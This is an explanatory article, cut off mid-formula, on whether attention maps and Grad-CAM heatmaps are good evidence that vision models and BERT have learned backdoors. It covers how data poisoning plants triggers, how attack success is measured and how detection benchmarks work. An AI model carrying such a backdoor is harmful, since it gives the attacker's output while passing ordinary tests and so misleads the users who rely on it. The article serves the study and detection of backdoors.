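# Attention maps as evidence that a vision model has learned a backdoor

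## Backdoors, attention weights and heatmaps

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a small patch in the corner of a picture, a faint pattern across the whole picture, an everyday object or a phrase. The model behaves as its user expects unless the trigger is present, in which case it produces the attacker's target output. Depending on the model's task, that target might be a wrong label, a planted sentence, a false screen location or a robot movement.

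Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea of a backdoor to deep learning in *BadNets*. They were worried about users who pay a cloud company to train their networks or download networks that strangers have trained. They built a street-sign classifier whose trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network labelled 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a user who tested it only on ordinary signs would have found nothing wrong.

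Researchers have since planted backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures, click on screens and steer robots. Their papers often include a heatmap, a picture that shows how important each image region supposedly is to the output. Typically, the bright area covers the trigger rather than the object the user asked about, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned the backdoor. Whether the heatmap supports that conclusion depends on what "learned" means and which numbers the heatmap displays.

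### How training plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning. They add the trigger to a small part of the training set and change the correct labels on those examples to their target. The model then trains normally on the mix of altered and unaltered data. The share of altered examples is called the poison rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a stealthier "clean-label" variant, in which the altered examples keep plausible labels, so a person checking the data sees no obvious mistakes.

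The training objective has one part for each kind of example. Write $D$ for the clean examples, $\tilde D$ for the poisoned ones, $f_\theta$ for the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the answer in the training data. Then

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in \tilde D}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\tilde y\big)$$

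The sum over $D$ pushes the model towards correct answers on clean inputs. The sum over $\tilde D$ pushes it towards the attacker's target $\tilde y$ on triggered inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, weights the two averages equally, so $\lambda=1$. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, give a more general formula, with a further term for how easily a person or a program could spot the altered images. They recover the BadNets attack by dropping that term and setting $\lambda=|\tilde D|/|D|$, which is about 0.01 at a poison rate of 1%. With this value, multiplying the whole loss by $|D|$ gives the plain sum of losses over every example, clean or poisoned, so the attack amounts to ordinary training on the pooled data set.

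This loss depends only on the model's outputs and has no term for attention, so training can produce any internal route from trigger to target that gives the right outputs. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoored model's heatmap will be bright at the trigger, and this has to be checked by examining the model. There are exceptions, such as one of Lyu's attacks on language models, in which the loss has an extra term that rewards some of the model's attention components for concentrating on the trigger. A heatmap of such a model would be bright at the trigger because the attacker trained the model to attend there.

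### What counts as having learned it

A backdoor has to be defined by the model's behaviour. A model has learned a backdoor if it outputs the attacker's target when the trigger is present but not when the trigger is absent, and a clean model (one with the same design and honest training) does not output the target on the same triggered input. Gu and colleagues included the comparison with a clean model from the start, in their formal goal that the backdoored network's prediction on a triggered input must differ from the honestly trained network's.

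Most papers lead with the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model outputs the attacker's target. For models that locate or outline objects, Abbasi and colleagues extend it to the share of triggered inputs that produce the misbehaviour the attacker wants. The number can mislead on its own. If the target is "speed limit", a classifier that gives every picture that label has a perfect attack success rate. Even a perfectly accurate classifier with no backdoor scores above zero if the test set contains images whose correct label is the target. With ten equally common classes, it scores 10%.

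The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model still gives the attacker's target. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that list the relations between objects in a picture, such as a car *in front of* a building. The attacker wants one particular relation to appear. The paper subtracts the false activation rate from the attack success rate and reports the difference. It counts false activations only where the target would be a wrong answer, so correct answers don't raise the false activation rate.

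Their results show how much the subtraction can matter. When they trained RelationFormer on poisoned data with no further refinements, the attack success rate was 21.4% and the false activation rate was 21.2%. The trigger made practically no difference, because the model had come to output the attacker's relation more often in general. The success rate alone would have suggested a weak but working backdoor. With the full attack, the rates were 48.5% and 4.7%, a gap of 43.8 points.

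The gap doesn't account for the trigger's effect on a model nobody tampered with. A sticker may hide part of a sign, or look a little like the attacker's target. Gu and colleagues measured this effect in a variant of their attack in which the yellow square was meant to produce a random wrong label. When the square was present, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3% in the backdoored network and from 90.0% to 82.0% in the clean one. An eight-point drop in the clean network matters little when the backdoored network loses 85 points, but a drop like that matters more when the backdoor's effect is small. After retraining for Swedish signs, the backdoored network lost 13.3 points to the trigger and the clean network lost 2.5, so roughly a fifth of the backdoored network's loss may have had nothing to do with the backdoor.

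A fuller score takes the clean model's difference away from the backdoored model's:

$$\big(B_{\text{trigger}}-B_{\text{no trigger}}\big)-\big(C_{\text{trigger}}-C_{\text{no trigger}}\big)$$

Here $B$ and $C$ are the rates at which the backdoored and clean models output the attacker's target. For RelationFormer, Chang and colleagues found that the clean model's rate was 0.7% both with and without the trigger, so there is nothing to subtract from the 43.8 points.

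### Attention weights

One kind of heatmap comes from inside the transformer, the design behind most current vision-language models. A transformer works on tokens, each a vector of numbers. The model cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. LLaVA-1.5 splits a 336-by-336-pixel image into 14-by-14-pixel patches, which gives a 24-by-24 grid of 576 image tokens. The tokens of the user's question are in the same sequence.

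In each layer, several parallel components called attention heads let tokens draw on one another. A head multiplies the vector of token $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$, and the vector of each token $j$ by another learned matrix to get a key $k_j$. The product of query and key is large when the two match. The head divides it by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of the key vector, and passes all the results through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

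$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d\big)}$$

This $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. Researchers commonly average it over the $H$ heads of a layer, $\bar\alpha_{ij}=\frac1H\sum_h\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$. The averaged table has one row per token, and a heatmap needs only one of them. In a transformer that classifies images, the natural choice is the row for the class token, an extra token whose final vector feeds the classifier. In a vision-language model, it is the row for the last input token, because that token determines the first token of the answer, as Fan and colleagues point out. The researcher keeps that row's weights for the image tokens, lays them out on the grid and colours each cell by its weight.

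To get a number out of the picture, add up the weights inside the trigger region $T$ and divide by the weights on all image tokens $I$:

$$\text{attention share on the trigger}=\frac{\sum_{j\in T}\bar\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in I}\bar\alpha_{ij}}$$

If attention were uniform, the trigger's share of the image attention would equal the fraction of the image it covers, which is called the area baseline. Some papers instead report attention entropy, a measure of how widely the weights spread. The share doesn't show how much attention the image receives overall. If the answer token puts only a tenth of its attention on the image and the rest on text, a share of 20% is 2% of the total.

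The area baseline also makes it too easy to conclude that a bright spot means something. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that in LLaVA-1.5 the same image tokens draw high attention whatever word the model is processing, even though they have no bearing on the word. Masking these "visual sink tokens" hardly changed performance. They traced the effect to extreme values in a few fixed entries of the token's vector, the same entries that are extreme in the start-of-text token, a well-known sink in language models. A trigger that lands on a sink will therefore exceed the area baseline even in a model with no backdoor. Sinks in vision transformers tend to be background patches with little information, so a flat coloured square might conceivably become one itself.

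Why can so much attention do so little? The weight is only half of what a head passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the content of token $j$ after the head's own learned transformation. A large weight on a very short vector $f(x_j)$ adds almost nothing to the sum. They checked this in BERT, a language model, where the token that separates passages of text attracts a great deal of attention. For that token, weight and vector length ran in opposite directions, with a rank correlation of −0.69, and its contribution turned out to be small. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). They proposed measuring the length of $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ in place of the weight alone. That is a better guide to what enters the sum, although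 it still stops at the exit of one head and leaves open what later layers do with the result.

How much an attention map shows about a model's answer can depend on the layer it comes from. Fan and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and redirected all the attention from text tokens to the image onto one randomly chosen image token, which a heatmap would show as a single bright dot. In the first two layers, this left the score on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, almost unchanged, at 61.98 against 61.95 for the untouched model. In the middle layers, it lowered the score to 49.42. Masking the most-attended tenth of the image tokens caused no loss in the first two layers but lowered the score to 54.09 in layers 9 to 15. A map from the middle layers of this model is therefore reasonable evidence of what the answer depends on, while a map from the first layers is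 almost none. If the caption doesn't give the layer, readers can't tell which kind of map they are looking at.

Averaging over heads can also make strong attention to a trigger in a few heads look like weak attention across all of them. In Lyu's backdoored BERT models, the trigger word received an average weight of 0.125 across all heads, with a standard deviation of 0.172. In the 1% of heads that concentrated on it most, the weight was 0.890.

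### Grad-CAM

The other family of heatmaps uses gradients, which measure how much an output would change if some internal value changed slightly. The best-known method is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), designed for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM usually takes its feature maps from the last convolutional layer, because late layers respond to complex things such as parts of objects but still keep a rough spatial layout.

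The user first picks an output to explain, usually the score $y^c$ for a class $c$ before the final softmax. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of that score with respect to every position of every feature map $A^k$, and averages over the $Z$ positions to get one weight per map:

$$w^c_k=\frac1Z\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

(Selvaraju and colleagues write this weight as $\alpha$, but it has nothing to do with attention weights.) The method then adds up the feature maps in proportion to their weights and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

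$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The researchers applied the ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the score for $c$. Regions that lower it are likely to belong to other classes, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. This matters for backdoors because, if a trigger works partly by suppressing the correct class, a map for the attacker's target class will not show that suppression.

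Grad-CAM's advantage over raw attention weights is that each map is specific to one output. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" highlights the cat and the map for "dog" highlights the dog, while an attention map is the same for both. Grad-CAM can also mislead, because it produces a map for any class, including one to which the network assigns a very low probability. The map for the attacker's target class can therefore highlight the trigger even when the network classifies the image correctly. A figure should include both the output that the map explains and the network's prediction.

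Low resolution is another limit. In VGG-16, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map has 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches it to the size of the image. A small patch may fill a single cell, and the smooth blob around it in the printed figure comes from the stretching. The weights are also based on a local linear approximation of everything the network does after the chosen layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps were very similar to those from occlusion, in which one covers each part of the image in turn and records the change in the score, and took far less computation. But occlusion is an intervention, meaning that it changes the image and measures the effect, whereas Grad-CAM only estimates that effect.

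### Four comparisons

A heatmap in a paper on backdoors usually comes from a backdoored model given an image with the trigger. Interpreting it properly requires the same measurement in three other conditions: the backdoored model with the same image without the trigger, a clean model with the triggered image, and the clean model with the untriggered image. For untriggered images, the measurement is taken over the region the trigger would have covered.

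Lyu made all four measurements for BERT models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. On texts without the trigger, the average attention to a word was 0.039 in clean models and 0.040 in backdoored ones. The trigger word drew 0.042 in clean models and 0.125 in backdoored ones, so average attention rose appreciably only when the backdoor and the trigger were both present. In the most concentrated 1% of heads, the trigger word drew 0.890 in backdoored models, but it also drew 0.210 in clean models, three times the 0.071 for words in texts without it. Some of that threefold difference is probably due to selection, because the trigger figure follows one word through the heads that attend to it most, while the other figure averages over many words. Anyone who had examined only the backdoored models would have attributed all of the 0.890 to the backdoor.

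Individual backdoored and clean models also overlap. Lyu looked for heads whose attention shifted from another word to the trigger. On IMDB film reviews, 79% of backdoored models and 10% of clean models had at least one such head among those that normally focus on emotionally loaded words. For heads that normally focus on neutral words, the figures on a set of Amazon reviews were 91% and 28%. Lyu then disabled all the heads that shifted to the trigger, and accuracy on triggered IMDB reviews rose by about 31 points. The trigger had been succeeding about 97% of the time, so most triggered reviews were still misclassified, which means these heads accounted for only part of the backdoor.

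An invented example shows how the comparisons work for an image. The trigger covers 4 of the grid's 576 image tokens, so uniform attention would give it 4/576, or about 0.7%. In the backdoored model, the trigger in the triggered image receives 20%, almost 29 times that baseline. A modest difference in scores can produce this share because the softmax magnifies differences. If all the other image tokens have equal scores, each trigger token needs a score only 3.6 higher than theirs for the four to reach 20% together. The table gives four sets of made-up results that the other conditions might produce. Its last column applies the double subtraction from the behavioural score to attention shares.

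| Invented case | Backdoored model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Clean model, no trigger | Left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction from training | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 19.1 points |
| Conspicuous patch | 0.7% | 18% | 0.7% | 2.0 points |
| Attention sink | 19% | 20% | 19% | 0 points |
| Learned position | 20% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0 points |

If training caused the attraction, the poisoned data taught the model to draw information from the patch, and the heatmap is decent evidence of that much. If the patch is just conspicuous, it would have drawn nearly all of the 20% without any poisoning, perhaps because it is the brightest thing in the picture. If the trigger happens to sit on a sink, that part of the image absorbs attention in both models whether or not the patch is there.

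The learned position is the difficult case, and it could arise if the attacker always put the trigger in the same corner during training. The model then uses that corner in every image, so the subtraction leaves nothing. Yet the backdoor may still work, since a model can check one corner every time and change its answer only when the patch is there. The subtraction would wrongly suggest that the model has no backdoor, and only the model's answers would reveal it.

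A map can also look convincing when the model's answers show no working backdoor. If a model has the shares from the row for attraction from training, but an attack success rate of 5% and a false activation rate of 4%, it has learned to register the patch but not to give the attacker's target. By the behavioural definition, it has no working backdoor. Conversely, if the share on the trigger is 0.7%, exactly the baseline, but the model gives the target on 96% of triggered images and 1% of the others, and the clean model never gives it, then the model has learned a backdoor that the map doesn't show. Information about the patch may have spread to other tokens in earlier layers, and the answer token could then pick it up from those. Finding the route would take an intervention, such as covering the patch or swapping internal features between a triggered and an untriggered run.

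## Image classifiers with a patch trigger: four networks compared

Heatmaps are easiest to compare with behaviour in a classifier with a patch trigger, because the network gives one label per image and the trigger covers a known spot. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*, Abad, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained thousands of such networks to find out which trigger properties make an attack work, and drew heatmaps for a few of them. They used four convolutional networks that were standard benchmarks in the 2010s: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Vision models have changed a great deal since then, but the study is still useful because AlexNet seemed to learn the backdoor poorly, so readers can see whether its heatmap differed too.

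### Which backdoors worked

The networks classified pictures from three collections: MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits in ten classes), CIFAR10 (60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, also in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (120,000 photographs in 200 classes). The trigger was a plain black, white or green square in a corner or in the middle of the image, and its sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side length. The poison rate was 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%. Abad and colleagues repeated each setting five times and count 10,800 backdoored networks and 60 clean ones.

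The researchers started with networks that already recognised everyday objects. They froze almost all the layers and retrained only the last one and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. This is a common way to save computing time. In AlexNet it produced an attack success rate of nearly 0%, so they retrained all three of its fully connected layers at the end. AlexNet therefore differed from the others in its training as well as its design.

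The size of the trigger mattered more than the poison rate. On CIFAR10, with a black square in the bottom-right corner and a poison rate of 1%, enlarging the square from 6% to 8% raised ResNet's attack success rate from 40% to over 90%. With the square in a top corner, the same enlargement raised GoogLeNet's rate from about 10% to over 80%. A network with no backdoor can also score 10% when there are ten classes, so GoogLeNet had probably learned nothing from the smaller squares. Colour could matter as much as size. With a 4% square in the bottom-left corner and a poison rate of 0.5%, changing the square from black to white raised GoogLeNet's rate from 10% to almost 90%.

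The best trigger position varied by dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR10, squares smaller than 8% generally worked worse in the middle than in the corners. On TinyImageNet, triggers in the middle worked, while most of those in the corners had a success rate of around 0%.

Abad and colleagues do not report a false activation rate, but on CIFAR10, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point in every network, even at the highest poison rate, so extra false activations were probably rare.

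### Thirty-two heatmaps

The heatmaps cover only one of these settings: CIFAR10, with a black 8% square in the top-left corner and a poison rate of 2%. Abad and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a backdoored and a clean version of each network. They mapped inputs with and without the trigger, each for the true label and the attacker's target label, which gave four maps per version and 32 in all. They compared the maps by eye and didn't measure how much of each one fell on the trigger.

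In the clean ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, adding the square left the map almost unchanged. The backdoored versions had much the same maps as the clean ones on ordinary images, but when the square was present, the bright area moved towards it. This shift was clearer in ResNet and VGG than in GoogLeNet. A square that was merely conspicuous would have shown up in the clean networks' maps too, so the poisoned training is the likely cause in these examples. The backdoored AlexNet's map instead spread over the whole image.

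The accuracies in the table are averages over all the triggers that Abad and colleagues tried.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR10, clean | Accuracy on CIFAR10, 2% poison rate | Attack success of 8% black corner triggers on CIFAR10 | Backdoored network's map of a triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 96.9% | 96.6% | Over 90% | Moves to the trigger |
| VGG-19 | 93.0% | 92.8% | Higher than ResNet's | Moves to the trigger |
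| GoogLeNet | 92.5% | 92.2% | Over 80% | Drifts towards the trigger |
| AlexNet | 85.2% | 84.4% | Conflicting accounts | Spreads over the whole image |

The maps are also coarse. ResNet-152 shrinks a 128-pixel image to a 4 by 4 grid by its last convolutional layer. The top-left cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, about ten times the area of the trigger, so a map can show a shift to that sixteenth of the image but not specifically to the trigger.

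### The AlexNet contrast

Abad and colleagues attribute AlexNet's diffuse map to its poor performance on the backdoor task. This explanation implies that the heatmap moves if and only if a network has learned the backdoor. The evidence for it is limited, because only two of the 32 maps come from the backdoored AlexNet with a triggered image, and AlexNet is the only network said to have failed to learn the backdoor.

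It isn't clear that AlexNet failed to learn the backdoor. The paper states that attacks on it never reached a high success rate, except with some triggers in the middle of CIFAR10 images. But elsewhere it reports rates as high as 80% on MNIST with an 8% white square, and says that an 8% black square in the bottom-right corner can reach a high rate on CIFAR10. It also describes the heatmap setting as one that ensures a successful backdoor. The text gives no success rate for the AlexNet in the heatmaps. If that network's backdoor worked, its diffuse heatmap failed to reveal a learned backdoor, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

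AlexNet also differs from the other networks in ways that could blur its map regardless of any backdoor. It was the least accurate of the four, and Selvaraju and colleagues found, in a study that involved no backdoor, that untrained people could use heatmaps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made identical predictions. AlexNet also applies dropout, a training technique that randomly blanks some of the values passing through a network, directly to the output of its convolutional layers, while VGG applies it later. Abad and colleagues suspect, but aren't certain, that this helped AlexNet resist the backdoor. It might also lead the network to use many positions in the image, since the values at any one of them may be blanked during training.

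Grad-CAM may suit AlexNet less well than ResNet and GoogLeNet. Those two networks average each feature map over all positions, then compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. For them, the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU divides the score exactly among the positions, apart from a constant. AlexNet's fully connected layers can treat the top-left corner differently from everywhere else. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, it can hide a strong dependence on one corner. Even for networks with a single fully connected layer, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that Grad-CAM maps need not reflect how the network computes the class score.

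This can't be the whole explanation, because VGG also has fully connected layers and its heatmap did move. But retraining VGG's batch-normalisation layers could change its feature maps, and AlexNet has no such layers. If AlexNet's convolutional layers stayed frozen, the clean and backdoored versions computed identical feature maps for any given image, and their heatmaps could differ only in how Grad-CAM weighted those feature maps. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, saying in one place that the convolutional layers stayed frozen and in another that some of them had to be unfrozen.

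A better test would compare networks of the same design that learned the backdoor to different degrees. Abad and colleagues had many such networks, including ResNets with success rates of 40% and over 90%, and could have plotted the share of each heatmap that fell on the trigger against the success rate. Their closest comparison was between AlexNet's last convolutional features for a 4% square, which never exceeded 20% success, and for an 8% square, which could reach a high rate. The features looked different, but a larger square changes more of the picture, so they would have looked different in a clean network too.

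A later paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025), keeps the design fixed by comparing two attacks on SAM2, a model that outlines objects in video. Ordinary poisoning in the style of BadNets failed to produce a reliable backdoor, and the attention maps of the model's image encoder were almost identical with and without the trigger. The paper's own attack worked, and its maps had a small, bright peak on the patch. AlexNet's peculiarities can't explain that result. But the two attacks train the model differently, so the successful one might create a peak for reasons that have little to do with whether the backdoor works. Together the two contrasts suggest that heatmaps sometimes reflect whether a model has learned a backdoor, but two cases are far too few to show how often.

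### True label and target label

AlexNet can produce a heatmap centred on a trigger. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an AlexNet on German traffic signs in 43 classes, with a small square as the trigger. It classified 96.9% of ordinary signs correctly and assigned the attacker's target label to 81.6% of triggered ones. They applied Grad-CAM to this network and to a clean AlexNet on the same images, with separate maps for the true label and the target label.

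The figure's 16 panels show attention maps for two networks, two labels and four inputs (no trigger, the original trigger, a synthetic one, and both together). The clean network's maps changed with the label but hardly at all with the trigger. In the backdoored network, the target-label map of a triggered image was bright at the trigger, while the true-label map looked different. The researchers reconstructed the synthetic trigger from the backdoored network, as a defender might. It succeeded 74.4% of the time, and the target-label map again highlighted the trigger area.

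The label makes a difference because Grad-CAM starts from the score of one class and keeps only the evidence in favour of it. Imagine a backdoored network with just two feature maps, one that responds to the sign and one that responds to the patch. Let $s$ and $p$ be their average values, each equal to 1 when its pattern is present and 0 otherwise, and suppose the scores are

$$y^{\text{true}}=2s-3p,\qquad y^{\text{target}}=-0.5s+4p$$

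Without the patch, the true label scores 2 and the target label scores −0.5. With the patch, the target scores 3.5 and the true label scores −1. The target-label map then shows only the patch, because the sign lowers the target's score and the ReLU removes negative contributions. The true-label map shows only the sign, because the patch lowers the true label's score. A researcher who drew only true-label maps could miss the backdoor, because the map would look normal even though the network had chosen the attacker's target.

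Xu and colleagues found that the backdoored network classified almost all ordinary images correctly, even though its maps for those images showed little response for either label. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a bright map means a network has learned something.

They also noticed that some of the 128 feature maps in the last convolutional layer reached much higher peak values when the trigger was present, so they deleted those whose peaks exceeded a threshold. The attack success rate fell from 81.6% to 48.4%, while accuracy on ordinary signs fell only from 96.9% to 95.2%. A stricter threshold reduced the success rate to 43.0% but lowered accuracy by about four more points. Because deleting features is an intervention, it gives better evidence than the heatmaps that those features carried part of the backdoor. Other features must have carried the rest, since nearly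 half of the triggered signs still produced the target.

### Triggers as large as the image

Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, repeated the exercise with triggers that covered the whole image and so had no specific location. They studied federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker controlled 30 of the 100 participants training a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR10 images. Each of the ten classes had its own trigger, a faint pattern that shifted colour values by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. The attack success rate averaged 88.8%, ranging from 79.1% for the dog trigger to 95.3% for the truck trigger.

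Hao and colleagues drew their heatmaps with LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM and designed to locate objects more finely than the last convolutional layer allows. On an ordinary image, the bright area was broad. The aircraft, deer and frog triggers made it more compact, while the bird trigger stretched it vertically. In general, the map of a triggered image resembled the map of the trigger alone.

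This trigger covers the whole image, so the share of the heatmap on the trigger is always 100%. These maps therefore can't be read like those for a patch, and only the shape of the bright area can be informative. Hao and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye.

The bigger problem is that the triggers also worked on a clean network. Hao and colleagues found an average success rate of 77.4% on a ResNet-18 trained without poisoned data, compared with 88.8% on the poisoned network, so poisoning added only 11.4 points. The attacker had tuned the patterns on a nearly finished model, and they came to resemble their classes (the ship trigger looks like a ship), so a clean network tends to respond to them too. Most of the effect is therefore not a learned backdoor by the behavioural definition. Hao and colleagues don't describe the clean network's maps, but these would probably have changed shape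 too, since its answers changed.

### Removing the highlighted patch

In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested patch triggers on a ResNet-18 that classified traffic signs and a ResNet-50 that classified ten kinds of ImageNet photographs. On ordinary images, the networks' Grad-CAM maps centred on the object. With one or two triggers present, the bright area either concentrated around the patches or dispersed. The researchers also checked the networks' answers and found that the triggers changed them, which is another reason not to treat AlexNet's diffuse map as a sign of failure.

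The TRIM defence divides an image into regions, paints over them one at a time with plausible filler and checks whether the label changes. In one example, a yellow square made the network label a cassette player as a tench, a kind of fish. Painting over six other regions, including a computer mouse and a sheet of paper, left the wrong label in place, but painting over the square restored the right one. In another example, a stop sign with a patch on it was labelled "turn left". Painting over individual letters or parts of the pole didn't change the label, but painting over the patch corrected it.

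These are two chosen examples, but the defence also worked on whole test sets. For a patch trigger on the ImageNet photographs, it cut the attack success rate from 96.0% to 6.0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.1% to 78.7%. TRIM finds the trigger without using the heatmaps. It first sets aside large regions, which are probably the main object or the background, and reuses earlier results for regions that closely resemble ones it has already checked. It then flags any remaining region whose removal changes the network's classification.

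## Scoring heatmaps against triggers planted on purpose

A heatmap is only useful as evidence of a backdoor if the method that produced it works. This is hard to test on ordinary photographs, because nobody knows exactly which pixels a network used to recognise a dog. With a planted trigger, the experimenter knows where the trigger is and that it changed the network's answer, so a good map of that answer should be bright there. Researchers often assume it will be. The test suite *BackdoorBench* (2024), for example, includes Grad-CAM as a tool that can show whether a trigger activates the backdoor.

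### What a planted trigger establishes

Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly, but gives the attacker's target label once someone adds the trigger. The two images differ only in the trigger pixels, so those pixels caused the change. But when researchers score a heatmap by treating the trigger's outline as the correct answer, they also assume that the network uses the whole trigger and nothing else.

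An accurate heatmap may not match the planted trigger, because the network may respond to only part of the trigger or also to the rest of the image. If a network responds to only one edge of a square trigger, an accurate map would highlight only that edge and get a poor score. In one benchmark, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but the star is meant to work only on wallets. The label then depends on both the wallet and the star, so a map that highlights both is accurate.

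A backdoor may also respond to patterns that the attacker never planted. In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) try to limit this by searching during training for other patterns that could act as the trigger. They aim for a backdoor that responds to little besides the planted pattern.

### Seven methods on 36 networks

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used planted triggers to compare seven heatmap methods. They put backdoors into 36 versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 or AlexNet that sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Half of the networks had a single target label and a grey square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target labels, each with its own trigger that differed from the others in texture, colour or shape. The trigger was either in the bottom-right corner or at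 a random position. The researchers took 100 photographs and drew maps for those on which the trigger caused the wrong label.

Four of the methods use gradients. Plain gradients measure how much the target's score would change with each pixel. Guided backpropagation does the same but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, which gives a cleaner picture. The third is Grad-CAM, and the fourth, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The other three methods change the image and record the effect on the network's output. Occlusion slides a window across the image, feature ablation alters fixed groups of pixels, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies.

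Lin and colleagues drew a box around the bright part of each map and compared it with the trigger's own box. The overlap score is the area inside both boxes divided by the area inside at least one of them. A perfect match scores 1, and two equal squares score 0.5 if one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width. To measure the recovery rate, the researchers replaced everything inside the map's box with pixels from the original photograph and counted how often the network returned to the correct label. The table shows the average scores for the 18 networks in each half.

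| Method | Overlap, one target | Recovery, one target | Overlap, eight targets | Recovery, eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.46 | 74% | 0.42 | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% | 0.48 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% | 0.29 | 68% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% | 0.53 | 66% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% | 0.51 | 87% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% | 0.44 | 82% |
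| LIME | 0.43 | 82% | 0.34 | 97% |

Grad-CAM had the lowest overlap in both halves, and its recovery rate varied widely between networks. With a single target, the rate averaged 88% on ResNet-50, 52% on AlexNet and 39% on VGG-16. On the last two, the bright area often covered only a small part of the trigger, and other maps missed it altogether. In one of the paper's illustrations, a yellow square makes the network label a harvester as a tench, but the map highlights the hay.

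Weak backdoors don't explain these scores. With a single target, the attack success rate was at least 91% in 17 of the 18 networks and 82% in the other. Even AlexNet, whose diffuse map Abad and colleagues later attributed to a poorly learned backdoor, reached 98% or more in five of six cases. In one VGG-16 with a 40-pixel trigger in the corner, the attack worked 99% of the time, but Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.17 and its recovery rate 13%.

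Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can reveal the entire trigger. LIME had the best recovery rates, but its overlap was mediocre, probably because many of its boxes were too large. A box that contains the whole trigger but has six times its area gets an overlap score of only 0.17, although replacing the box's contents removes the trigger completely. Settings also affected the results, because occlusion moves its window in fixed steps, which suited triggers in the corner better than triggers elsewhere. For 60-pixel triggers on VGG-16, occlusion's recovery rate was 45% in the corner and 9% at random positions.

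The recovery test also suggests that a network doesn't always use the whole trigger. In some images the box covered nearly all of the trigger, but the few pixels left uncovered were enough to produce the attacker's target. An accurate map may therefore highlight only part of the trigger.

### BackX and the conditions for a fair test

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object that Lin and colleagues could not guarantee that the trigger alone changed the network's answer. They also consider comparing regions too crude. They set out four conditions for a fair test. The test must leave the network unchanged, which rules out retraining it on altered images. The images must resemble the training data, since a network may behave oddly on photographs with blank holes in them. There must be a correct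 answer to check the map against, and the score must change when the map does. They score their own benchmark, BackX, at 3.5 out of four on these conditions, higher than any alternative they rated.

BackX scores maps pixel by pixel. Let $x$ be the original image, $\tilde x$ the same image with the trigger, and $S$ a mask that equals 1 for the top $k$% of pixels in the heatmap and 0 elsewhere. The repaired image is

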